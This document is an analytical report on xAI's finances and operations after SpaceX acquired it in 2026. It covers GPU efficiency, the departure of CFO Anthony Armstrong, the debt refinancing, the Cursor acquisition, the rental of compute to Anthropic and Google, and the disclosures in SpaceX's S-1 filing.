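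There are only indirect signs of how well the chips were working by then. The headline of *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) says Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, so he evidently thought some were still doing it. Wasted chips had also become easier to put a price on, because SpaceX was now renting capacity to rivals. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026), citing The New York Times, says Musk pressed technical staff to focus more on revenue per GPU than on technical benchmarks.

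Revenue is harder to fake than MFU, since rerunning an old test doesn't bring in money. But it is a poor guide for a research team, because a chip rented to a customer earns money this month, while one used to train the next Grok earns nothing until the model is finished and may earn nothing even then.

Musk was also still looking for more hardware. In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the company was on course for about 1.44 million. In early December, Musk asked cloud companies for GB300s to run Grok for its users, so that Colossus II could be kept for training, according to *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok* (D'Orazi, 2026). The extra chips' contribution to training depends heavily on the new software. At 11%, all 660,000 would do the work of about 180,000 at 40%.

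## The departure of finance chief Anthony Armstrong

xAI lost its finance chief in the same week as the April memo. On Thursday 9 April 2026, The Information reported that Anthony Armstrong had left, about six months after his appointment. It cited two people familiar with the matter and described a broader wave of senior exits, according to Babu, in *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports*. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, asked xAI to confirm the exit and say whether it had appointed a successor, and got no answer either.

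By 7 May, The Information had updated its leadership chart to show that Armstrong left in April. Neither Armstrong nor the company has publicly given a reason, and his next job is unknown.

### Liberatore, Banki and Armstrong

Armstrong's predecessor, Mike Liberatore, spent about three months at xAI, joining in April 2025 after almost nine years at Airbnb and leaving in late July. In that time he reportedly helped raise $10 billion and expand the data centres (Estrada, 2025, *The exit of Elon Musk’s xAI CFO is the latest example*). The Financial Times later reported, according to Reuters, that he had clashed with members of Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and aggressive financial targets.

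Liberatore joined OpenAI that September. CFO Dive wrote that he had taken its top finance post, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025) says he became business finance officer, overseeing AI infrastructure spending and reporting to chief financial officer Sarah Friar.

X still had its own finance chief, Mahmoud Reza Banki, after xAI bought it. In October 2025 Musk gave both jobs to Armstrong.

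Armstrong held several senior posts at the bank Credit Suisse before becoming Morgan Stanley's head of technology mergers in 2015, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk names Anthony Armstrong as xAI’s new CFO* (2025). At Morgan Stanley he advised Musk on the $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022. When Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, the US government's cost-cutting effort, Armstrong was a senior adviser to the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

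X needed advertisers, many of whom had left after Musk relaxed its content rules, and xAI needed money for data centres. X's advertising revenue fell from $2.32 billion in 2023 to $1.73 billion in 2024 and recovered only to $1.84 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's June filing. When Armstrong was hired, the recruiter Shawn Cole told CFO Dive to expect "large-scale fundraising, balance-sheet cleanup at X" and heavy spending on AI infrastructure.

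In November 2025, an xAI subsidiary sold computing equipment and rented it back, a deal that SpaceX records as about $4.5 billion of debt. The $20 billion funding round followed in January, although Musk had dismissed a September report of a $10 billion round as "fake news". In February, SpaceX bought xAI. Armstrong's part in these deals isn't public, but he had done similar work for most of his career.

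### How the job shrank

At an independent start-up, much of a finance chief's most important work is raising money from investors, negotiating with lenders and reporting to both. The merger took most of this work away from Armstrong. xAI's investors became SpaceX shareholders, so they now looked to SpaceX for their returns. SpaceX also decided how to divide its money among rockets, satellites and AI, and told investors that if it needed fewer data centres, it could move that spending to its other businesses.

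By 27 February, Armstrong reported to SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, according to an earlier version of the chart from The Information.

A division still needs someone to set budgets, watch costs and close the accounts each quarter, and there was more of this work than usual in early 2026. Because Musk had controlled all three companies, SpaceX recast its accounts back to 2023 to include the past results of xAI and X. That work requires a good knowledge of accounting rules, so a former head of mergers was not an obvious choice to lead it.

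### What happened to the debts

For a month after the merger, xAI and X still had their own large lenders. The table shows their main debts, with figures from SpaceX's filing. The interest rates include fees, except for the bonds, where the filing gives only the basic rate.

| Debt | Borrowed | Owed at the end of 2025 | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X floating-rate loan | 2022 | $6.5 billion | 12.4% |
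| X fixed-rate loan | February and April 2025 | $6.0 billion | 9.8% |
| xAI fixed-rate loan | June 2025 | $1.0 billion | 11.9% |
| xAI floating-rate loan | June 2025 | $1.0 billion | 12.5% |
| xAI bonds | June 2025 | $3.0 billion | 12.5% |

At these rates, interest on the $17.5 billion total was about $2 billion a year, more than X earned from advertising in 2025. Both X loans stemmed from the Twitter purchase, on which Armstrong had advised, because the 2025 loan replaced earlier borrowing for that deal. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley held $13 billion of the debt until early 2025, when they sold it to investors, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

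Besides being costly, these debts needed urgent attention because buying xAI on 2 February had put SpaceX in technical default on a $1.5 billion credit line from a group of banks. Its new subsidiaries owed more than the credit agreement allowed. Banks that lend to a parent company often set such limits because a subsidiary's own creditors have first claim on the subsidiary's assets.

The default did little immediate harm, since SpaceX had borrowed nothing on the credit line, but leaving it unresolved before a share sale would have been awkward. On 2 March the banks waived the default, and SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. SpaceX used it to repay all five debts in the table.

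That day, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was telling lenders to expect full repayment, without disclosing where the money would come from. The bridge loan became public on 23 April, two weeks after the news of Armstrong's exit, when *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (Wang and French, 2026) described excerpts from SpaceX's confidential registration document.

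Interest on the new loan cost less than half as much as on the five old debts, even though SpaceX had borrowed $2.5 billion more than it needed to repay them. The loan's rate was 4.58% at the end of March, or about $920 million a year. X's lenders had relied mainly on a social network that had lost many of its advertisers, while SpaceX's lenders could also count on its satellite internet business, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025.

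Four of the five debts carried penalties for early repayment. At the percentages in SpaceX's filing, the penalties come to about $670 million, which the savings from lower interest would cover in a little over seven months.

Wang and French write that the bridge loan helped reduce SpaceX's total debt from $22.05 billion to $20.07 billion, but the two figures don't seem to cover the same debts. SpaceX borrowed more than it repaid, and the lower figure probably leaves out about $4.6 billion in other financing that the company owed at the end of 2025, nearly all of it from the November equipment deal.

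By 31 March the group's total borrowing was $29.1 billion, according to SpaceX. Excluding the bridge loan, it was about $9.1 billion, roughly twice the other financing at the end of December. Much of the increase probably paid for more AI equipment. The refinancing made xAI's old debts cheaper, but the group's total borrowing kept growing.

The main operating companies of X and xAI also guaranteed the bridge loan, so its lenders could pursue them if SpaceX failed to pay. The loan agreement restricted borrowing by subsidiaries, so whoever ran xAI's finances could no longer arrange a large loan without considering its terms. This further reduced the work available to a former investment banker.

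In June SpaceX replaced the bridge loan too. It was set to raise $25 billion on 23 June in its first bond sale, at a relatively wide premium over US government bonds, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026). Most of the money was for repaying the bridge loan, Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reports. Without the bond sale, SpaceX would have had to repay the loan from the proceeds of its share sale within six months.

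The new bonds pay between 5.35% and 6.65%. That is more than the bridge loan cost, but about half what xAI had been paying a year earlier.

### Redundancy or instability

The simplest explanation for Armstrong's exit is that SpaceX no longer needed him. A merger leaves two finance chiefs, and the one from the acquired company usually has the weaker claim to stay. Cole told CFO Dive in April that the post might be becoming a divisional role, focused on reporting and preparing for the share sale, and that Armstrong may always have been "more of a transitional hire".

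The October forecast is better evidence that Armstrong's role was transitional than Cole's comment, which was an outsider's view given after Armstrong had left. In that forecast, his job was largely to raise money and repair X's balance sheet. By early March, xAI had raised $20 billion and SpaceX had repaid X's loans. SpaceX submitted its draft registration document around 1 April, about a week before the news of Armstrong's departure.

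xAI had lost two finance chiefs in less than nine months, and the merger cannot explain the first departure, Liberatore's. Estrada quotes Michael Morris, a professor at Columbia Business School, who put turnover among Musk's direct reports at Tesla at 44%, compared with about 9% at Meta, Amazon and Netflix. Morris said analysts blamed Musk's demanding style and saw the same pattern at X and xAI. This explanation fits Liberatore's departure better than that of Armstrong, who was reporting to Johnsen by the end of February.

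The timing is also a little odd for a planned exit. SpaceX hoped to list its shares in June, and investors were likely to ask hard questions about xAI's spending. A company would normally want the person who knew the figures to stay another two months. X's advertising business, which had been half of Armstrong's job, also had not recovered.

Redundancy is still the more likely explanation, because the finance chief's job would have shrunk even at a calm, well-run company. Redundancy doesn't rule out a disagreement, however. Armstrong may have resigned because he didn't want the smaller job, or Musk may have wanted him out along with the rest of the old management.

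No successor's name has become public, which slightly favours the view that Armstrong's post was redundant, though a subsidiary can fill such a job without announcing it. If xAI had soon hired another finance chief with the same duties, redundancy would be hard to argue. The terms of Armstrong's exit would be stronger evidence. A negotiated settlement that let him keep his shares would suggest an orderly departure, while giving up a large block of them two months before the listing would point to a quarrel.

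The press reported Liberatore's clashes a little over two months after he left, but no similar report of a dispute has surfaced in the eight months since Armstrong's departure.

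## April to June 2026: an option to buy Cursor and the renting out of data centres

In April 2026, xAI had around 500,000 GPUs and a coding product that some of its staff avoided. Over the next two months, SpaceX obtained and then exercised an option to buy Cursor, a coding company with the customers and data that xAI lacked. SpaceX also agreed to rent about 435,000 GPUs to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's main rivals.

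### Staff who preferred other tools

Bloomberg wrote in April that xAI employees had "sometimes" been reluctant to code with Grok and that "certain staffers" used Claude. Gizmodo later summarized Bloomberg's reporting in stronger terms than the April article, writing that even the xAI staff who liked coding with AI didn't use Grok and frequently used Claude.

Engineers at any AI company try competitors' products, and some have to so they can compare them. But xAI's staff worked alongside the people who could fix Grok's faults. If even a minority of the staff still preferred Claude, outside customers had little reason to choose Grok.

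### The Cursor agreement

Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, makes a program that helps developers write software with AI. Its customers pay a monthly subscription and choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Semafor, Cursor pays those companies for the computing its customers use and is one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Cursor also had its own models.

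On 21 April SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). On 1 June SpaceX gave fuller terms in its amended S-1, the registration document for its share sale.

Under the first of two contracts, SpaceX would give Cursor capacity on a GPU cluster, and the companies would work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and possibly build new ones. The second gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor.

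If SpaceX bought Cursor after going public, it would pay in shares, priced at their average over the seven trading days before the purchase closed. It would have to issue 400 million shares at $150 each, or 500 million at $120. Cursor's owners would get $60 billion worth of stock either way, but SpaceX's other shareholders would be left with a smaller percentage of the company if the share price fell before closing.

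If SpaceX walked away from the deal, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee under the option agreement and $8.5 billion in deferred fees under the computing agreement. It would owe the same if Cursor ended the option agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it. Once SpaceX was a public company, it would have to pay these fees in cash.

This made the option close to a commitment to buy. SpaceX would lose $10 billion by walking away, so buying Cursor would cost only $50 billion more than not buying it. SpaceX had a financial reason to back out only if it came to value Cursor at less than $50 billion. Before the deal, Cursor was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of more than $50 billion, with Nvidia likely to take part, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026).

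The price was about twice Cursor's valuation five months earlier, and nearly a quarter of what SpaceX had paid in February for all of xAI, including X and the data centres.

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June. Four days later the company announced that it was exercising the option, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Waiting for the listing let SpaceX pay with publicly traded shares, which Cursor's investors could value more easily than private stock. The purchase closed in August.

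### Why coding data helps

SpaceX told investors that it can improve its models with the "context-rich, verifiable data" that AI-assisted coding produces, including programmers' requests, their repeated attempts at a problem and their software design decisions.

Suppose a developer asks Cursor why a calendar app shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. Cursor can record the request, the files the model read and the change it proposed. It can also record whether the developer kept the change, what they then edited by hand, and whether the program passed its tests.

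xAI could use such a record in several ways. The request, the faulty program and the tests make a ready-made task for reinforcement learning. The developer's own corrections can serve as examples of good answers in post-training. With enough records, xAI could also pick out the kinds of request that a model handles only some of the time, which teach it the most.

Cursor's data has limits. Developers in a hurry may keep code that breaks a week later, so their acceptance of code is an unreliable sign of its quality. Businesses often forbid their suppliers to train on private code. Many of the answers in Cursor's records came from Claude or OpenAI's models, and AI companies commonly bar customers from using a model's output to build a competitor. The developers' requests and corrections were therefore probably worth more to xAI than the answers.

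Still, this was a better remedy for xAI's weakness in coding than more GPUs, because Cursor could supply a steady flow of problems from working programmers. xAI would have needed a popular coding tool to collect them itself, and it had struggled to build one.

Cursor also offered a way to sell Grok. Programmers who would not have opened xAI's own tool might try Grok inside a program they already used, especially if Grok was cheap. Semafor thought the rising price of Claude Code gave Grok an opening. Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that the two companies introduced their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July.

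### Anthropic and Google rent the chips

Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference on 6 May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers had been running into usage limits. Under a deal announced that week, Anthropic would get all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 GPUs, while xAI continued on Colossus II.

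Anthropic soon took part of Colossus II as well. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said Anthropic would add GB200 chips there during June and use them mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. By 1 June, SpaceX was giving the total across both sites as about 325,000 GPUs, which implies roughly 100,000 in Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5.

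The original Colossus suited Anthropic's purpose better than xAI's. Its ageing network and mixture of chips hamper large training runs but matter much less for inference.

Google followed on 5 June. It described its agreement as short-term "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. Google had invested early in SpaceX and had an executive on SpaceX's board.

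The table combines SpaceX's terms for Anthropic with those that The Next Web and The Dallas Express report for Google. The hourly prices assume 730 hours in a month.

| | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Period at the full fee | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Price per GPU per month | About $3,850 | About $8,360 |
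| Price per GPU per hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |
| Either side may leave | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months | On 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |

Google could also leave early, or pay less, if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September.

Besides GPUs, Anthropic's price includes ordinary processors, storage and networking, and Google's includes processors and memory. Google pays more than twice as much per GPU, and newer chips probably account for much of the difference.

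If 190,000 of Anthropic's GPUs are H100s or H200s, all of Google's are Blackwells, and a Blackwell counts as two and a half H100s, then Anthropic pays about $3.25 an hour for the equivalent of one H100 and Google pays about $4.60. Google may have accepted the higher price because it needed the capacity urgently and didn't expect to keep it for long.

### What the contracts are worth

Anthropic's full fee is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's entire 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. Together, the two contracts would bring in about $26 billion a year, more than all of SpaceX earned in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*).

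Over their full terms, the contracts would be worth about $75 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at nearly $45 billion, and Google's would be about $30 billion. But the customers have committed to far less. Under the original S-1 of 20 May, which Willison (2026) quotes, either side could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice. In the June version, this right began only after the first three months.

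Anthropic was therefore committed for about six months, and Google is committed until about the end of March 2027. At the full rates, these commitments are worth $7.5 billion and $5.5 billion, or about $13 billion in total. The reduced fees for May and June lower Anthropic's amount.

SpaceX reported a similar figure in its second-quarter results, with $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the computing agreements it signed that quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That was less than a fifth of the $75 billion, probably because SpaceX counted only what its customers could not cancel.

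The computing agreements were already bringing in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, when the AI segment's total revenue rose 247% from a year earlier to $2.56 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* attributes the segment's money "almost entirely" to renting out GPUs. That overstates their share of revenue, which was a little over 60%, but it fairly describes the growth. If SpaceX had no such contracts a year earlier, the rest of the segment, including Grok and X, grew by about 30%, to $0.96 billion.

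*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's third-quarter revenue was $7.56 billion, more than SpaceX's connectivity business, which includes Starlink, earned. Three months of Anthropic's full fee would make up about half of the segment's total. Reflection AI, another AI developer, had also become a customer, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In July SpaceX was reportedly negotiating to supply the Pentagon too.

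### Surplus chips or a second business?

One explanation for the rentals is that xAI had built more data-centre capacity than it could use. Fortune (2026) reported the day after Amodei's speech that Grok hadn't filled the original Colossus. The article cites an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

SpaceX's own wording supports this. In the original S-1, it described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive. By 1 June, it had changed the phrase to "a portion of the compute capacity". Its lawyers may have wanted a more precise phrase, or SpaceX may have wanted to keep prospective shareholders from asking why it had bought so many chips it didn't use. Elsewhere in the amended document, SpaceX still says it intends to sell its "excess capacity".

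xAI had too few customers to need all its chips for inference, but it was also behind its rivals, which would normally be a reason to use the spare chips for training. Its poor efficiency was another reason to keep them, since a laboratory that gets only 11% of its chips' potential output needs more chips to train the same model. xAI must have found that many of its chips added little to its main training runs. The old network and the delays in connecting the sites make this plausible.

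The rent was also attractive compared with what xAI was getting from the chips. At 11% utilization, the 325,000 GPUs would do as much training as about 89,000 at a company that reached 40%. Renting 89,000 GPUs at the rate Anthropic paid would cost about $340 million a month, while SpaceX was collecting $1.25 billion. The comparison is rough because the 11% may include idle time and different kinds of work, but the rent would still be higher even if the estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

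SpaceX presents the rentals as a business in their own right. It told investors that the rentals might make it a competitor to specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and that AI companies would set themselves apart mainly through physical infrastructure rather than models. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX could charge a premium because customers needed computing power immediately and a large data centre can take years to build. Available computing power was xAI's greatest strength, and renting it out brought in revenue without waiting for a better Grok.

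Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* underestimates how long SpaceX would take to recover its costs. It calculates that SpaceX could do so in 2.2 months, even if the costs were double the figure SpaceX disclosed. But 2.2 months of Anthropic's fee is $2.75 billion, or about $8,500 for each GPU. An H100 has typically sold for $25,000 or more, so the calculation can't include the full price of the chips. At $25,000 each, the GPUs alone would take six and a half months to pay off, which would still be quick but doesn't account for buildings, electricity or staff.

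The bigger doubt is whether the customers will stay. Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the 90-day clause lets SpaceX reclaim its chips if Grok needs them, but may also let customers leave when they find cheaper capacity. Google has called its deal short-term, and Meta was reportedly discussing a computing deal of its own with Anthropic, worth up to $10 billion over two years. SpaceX has guaranteed about $20 billion of lease payments on xAI's equipment, which it will owe whether or not Anthropic stays.

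SpaceX is also spending much more than it collects in rent. The AI segment's capital spending was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, a full year of Anthropic's fee would cover just under half of a year's spending. For SpaceX as a whole, Gerut reports capital spending of $19.6 billion in the third quarter, against an operating profit of $2.79 billion.

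### Whether enough was left for Grok

SpaceX told investors on 1 June that it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models as well as for Anthropic. If xAI had between 500,000 and 550,000 GPUs that spring, the Anthropic deal left it with between 175,000 and 225,000. That was enough for a very large training run. A few days earlier, Musk had announced new training software for a cluster of about that size, 220,000 GB300s.

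Without new deliveries, providing Google's 110,000 GPUs would have left xAI with only 65,000 to 115,000 to train its models and run Grok for its users. But deliveries continued, and the September forecast implies that SpaceX had about 780,000 GPUs by then. Subtracting Anthropic's and Google's shares leaves about 345,000 for SpaceX's own work and its smaller customers. The assurance was therefore plausible, but it depended on new chips arriving on time.

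It also depended on the training software. At 11%, 200,000 GPUs do as much training as 55,000 at 40%, which would be a small share for a company trying to overtake Anthropic. If xAI could reach 40%, the same 200,000 GPUs would do as much training as about 727,000 at 11%, more than its entire fleet in April. It could rent out most of its chips and still train more than before.

Better software would also increase the training Grok loses for each GPU rented out. A GPU that xAI runs at 40% does 3.6 times as much training as one it runs at 11%, while the rent stays the same. Renting to Anthropic was an easy decision at 11%, but at 40% SpaceX would have to decide whether $3,850 a month was worth more than the training it was giving up. The 90-day clause would then become valuable to SpaceX.

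In early December, Musk was looking for GB300s to rent while SpaceX was renting its own chips to competitors. To take them back from Anthropic, SpaceX would have to wait 90 days and give up $3,850 a month for each one. The search doesn't prove that the assurance was wrong when SpaceX gave it, because Grok's needs had grown since June and Cursor's customers had added to them.

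## May and June 2026: what SpaceX told investors about xAI

On 20 May 2026, six weeks after the April memo, SpaceX made public the S-1 registration document it had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for its share sale. The document gave outsiders their first detailed look at xAI's finances. SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and its shares began trading on 12 June.

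Buyers got a little over 4% of SpaceX for that money. The sale valued the group at about 95 times its 2025 revenue, and about 40% above SpaceX and xAI's combined $1.25 trillion valuation in the February merger. Axios later put the sale at $86 billion, which probably includes extra shares the banks had an option to buy.

SEC staff read the filing and ask for changes where it seems incomplete or unclear, but they do not decide whether the company is a good investment. A company can be liable for false statements and for leaving out facts that a reasonable investor would have thought important. After the sale, a shareholder group argued that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI.

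### What xAI cost SpaceX

SpaceX divides its results into three segments. Space is mainly rockets, Connectivity is mainly Starlink, and AI combines xAI and X. The table uses figures from SpaceX's amended filing of 1 June. Connectivity was the only profitable segment.

| | AI, 2025 | AI, first quarter of 2026 | Connectivity, 2025 | Connectivity, first quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
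| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $11.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$6.4 billion | −$2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −$1.2 billion | −$0.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion |

The AI segment lost about $2 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about $3 in the first quarter of 2026. Its losses exceeded Starlink's profit in both periods. SpaceX had an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025, but would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion without the AI segment.

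Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, so leaving it out makes the AI segment, which mostly buys chips, look much healthier. Annual depreciation also depends on how long the equipment is expected to last. SpaceX assumes that servers last five to six years, which would make a $30,000 GPU cost $5,000 to $6,000 a year. If newer chips made it obsolete after three years, its actual cost would be $10,000 a year.

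The AI segment took 61% of the group's capital spending in 2025 and 76% in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent more than in all of 2024. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in those three months. The company planned to spend the proceeds of the share sale on AI data centres, rockets and satellites. At the first-quarter rate, $75 billion would pay for just under two and a half years of capital spending on AI alone.

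All these figures stop at 31 March, so they show the business Nicolls took over, just before he reorganised it and before Anthropic began paying rent. More encouragingly, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March, up from 89 million three months earlier. But SpaceX warned that Grok's downloads and activity had fallen at times.

### A market nearly as large as the US economy

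SpaceX told investors it had identified the largest "total addressable market" in human history, worth $28.5 trillion. The term means the sales a company could make if it won every possible customer. The total is close to the annual economic output of the United States. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the total, or 93%.

| Part of the AI market | SpaceX's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
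| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |

Business applications account for $22.7 trillion, or about 80%, of the $28.5 trillion. Companies spend far less than that on software today, so the estimate presumably includes a lot of work that employees now do. Macrohard was supposed to do this kind of work, but it was reportedly on hold in March.

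The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about 0.01% of the market SpaceX claimed for it, while Connectivity already had about 0.7% of a $1.6 trillion market. SpaceX said in its risk factors that it had few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors. It also warned that its market estimates depended partly on its own assumptions and might be wrong. Such estimates are common in share sales, and nobody expects a company to win the whole market.

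Investors who accepted the $28.5 trillion figure were therefore counting mostly on xAI, which was losing more money than any other part of SpaceX and which most of its founders had just left.

### How SpaceX described the reorganisation

SpaceX's main account of xAI's troubles is in a risk factor that runs over two pages. In the heading, SpaceX described the AI segment as "recently formed" and "still being fully integrated and optimized". It said it had to put in place a management team and structure able to work at the pace its strategy required, along with the controls a large company needs, and that many of these steps were "not yet complete".

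The risk factor mentions personnel changes and "organizational restructurings" but does not name Nicolls or any co-founder, or give the number of people who had left. SpaceX listed "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" as problems that "may" arise during a period of change, although all eleven co-founders had already left.

A risk factor warning that something may happen can mislead readers if it has already happened, and US courts have sometimes ruled against companies on that ground. SpaceX has a partial defence in another risk factor, about recruiting, where it wrote that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" as it tried to expand the AI business. By writing "continued", SpaceX acknowledged that people had been leaving. SpaceX also said that the tight labour market had made it harder to recruit engineers, particularly for AI.

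In the S-1, SpaceX called Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" and described the restructuring as "consistent with the maturation process of rapidly scaling AI platforms". The tone was very different from that of Musk's post about rebuilding xAI or Nicolls's April memo.

SpaceX's lawyers could defend both accounts, because a model can be among the most advanced in the world and still trail those of three rivals. But a reader who had seen only the S-1 would have had a hard time guessing that xAI's president thought the company was behind.

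The filing's summary also omits how well xAI used its chips. SpaceX said that owning its data centres let it train models "at lower cost and higher velocity". But the only operating measure in the summary's table for the AI segment is one of size, the electricity its computers can draw, which had reached about one gigawatt. The Information had already reported that xAI was getting about 11% of its chips' potential output in training. That figure was probably more useful for valuing the data centres than knowing who had founded the company.

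### The complaint from SOC Investment Group

On 6 May, two weeks before the S-1 became public, SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to check SpaceX's accounts, its dealings with Musk's other businesses and the independence of its auditor, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026). SOC advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions. It owned no SpaceX shares and was already a critic of the company.

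The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, has worked for SpaceX since 2012. In its report, it drew attention to the company's significant transactions with related parties, which SOC also thought deserved a close look.

SOC wrote to the SEC again on 16 June, four days after trading began. This time it complained about xAI. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), it made three points:

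- SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March.
- It had not mentioned Musk's March post about rebuilding xAI.
- It had not discussed whether these events called for an impairment test, which checks whether assets are still worth what the accounts say.

SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company.

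SOC pointed in particular to the note on subsequent events, where a company describes important events that happened after its financial year ended but before it issued its accounts. SpaceX had used the note to report the February merger, but not the departures that came with it. This is one of SOC's weaker arguments, because accounting rules require a company to include an event only if the accounts would be misleading without it. The usual examples are mergers, large loans and lawsuits, and staff departures rarely qualify.

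The complaint is stronger against the risk factors. SpaceX was asking investors to pay for a huge expansion in AI, and listed its "world-class talent" among its strengths. A reasonable investor would probably want to know that Musk was the only founder of the AI business still there.

None of this was secret, however. Newspapers had covered nearly every exit, and Musk had used his own social network to make the remark about rebuilding. Professional investors would have known. The omission mattered more to members of the public who relied on the prospectus, and SOC's second letter came too late to help anyone who bought in the original sale.

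### How impairment testing works

A company lists its assets in its accounts at a book value, which usually starts from what it paid. If an asset can no longer earn enough to justify that value, the company has to write it down and report the difference as a loss. The rules differ for goodwill and equipment, and xAI's business involved both.

Goodwill is the amount a company pays for another business above the fair value of everything it can identify and price separately, such as buildings, patents and customer contracts, after subtracting debts. If a company pays $30 billion for a business with $20 billion of such assets after debts, it records the other $10 billion as goodwill. That amount covers things like the skill of the staff and products the business may develop.

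SpaceX tests its goodwill every year on 1 October, and sooner if something suggests a problem. It can first judge whether the business is more likely than not to be worth less than its book value. If so, it has to estimate what the business is worth, which it does by forecasting future cash and comparing the business with similar listed companies. If the business in the example is worth $24 billion against a book value of $30 billion, SpaceX writes off $6 billion of goodwill. If it is worth $15 billion, SpaceX writes off only $10 billion, because that is all the goodwill there is.

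The forecasts leave a lot of room for opinion because money expected in the distant future is worth less today, and how much less depends on the discount rate. At 10% a year, $100 billion arriving in ten years is worth about $39 billion now. At 15%, which an appraiser might choose for a riskier business, it is worth about $25 billion. The loss of senior researchers could justify a higher rate, a lower forecast, or both.

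The company tests chips and data centres for impairment only when something suggests that it may not recover their cost, rather than every year. It first adds up the cash it expects the equipment to generate, without discounting it to present value. A cluster with a book value of $5 billion passes if the company expects it to generate $6 billion, even if nobody would pay more than $4 billion for it today. If the company expects only $4.5 billion, the cluster fails and is written down to its $4 billion market value.

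SOC had a reasonable basis for asking about a goodwill impairment test. SpaceX lists poor financial performance and changes in how it uses an asset among the warning signs for goodwill, and US accounting rules also mention changes in management, key personnel and strategy. All three changed at xAI in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX reported that its annual tests through 2025 had found no impaired goodwill, but the last test date was 1 October 2025, when eight of the eleven co-founders were still at xAI.

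### Why the $250 billion price left little to write down

A warning sign leads to a write-down only if the book value is too high, and SpaceX's accounting for the merger kept xAI's book value low.

In an ordinary purchase, SpaceX would have added xAI's assets to its accounts at their current value and recorded the rest of the $250 billion as goodwill. The goodwill would have been very large. At the end of 2025, all the assets of SpaceX, xAI and X together had a book value of only $92 billion.

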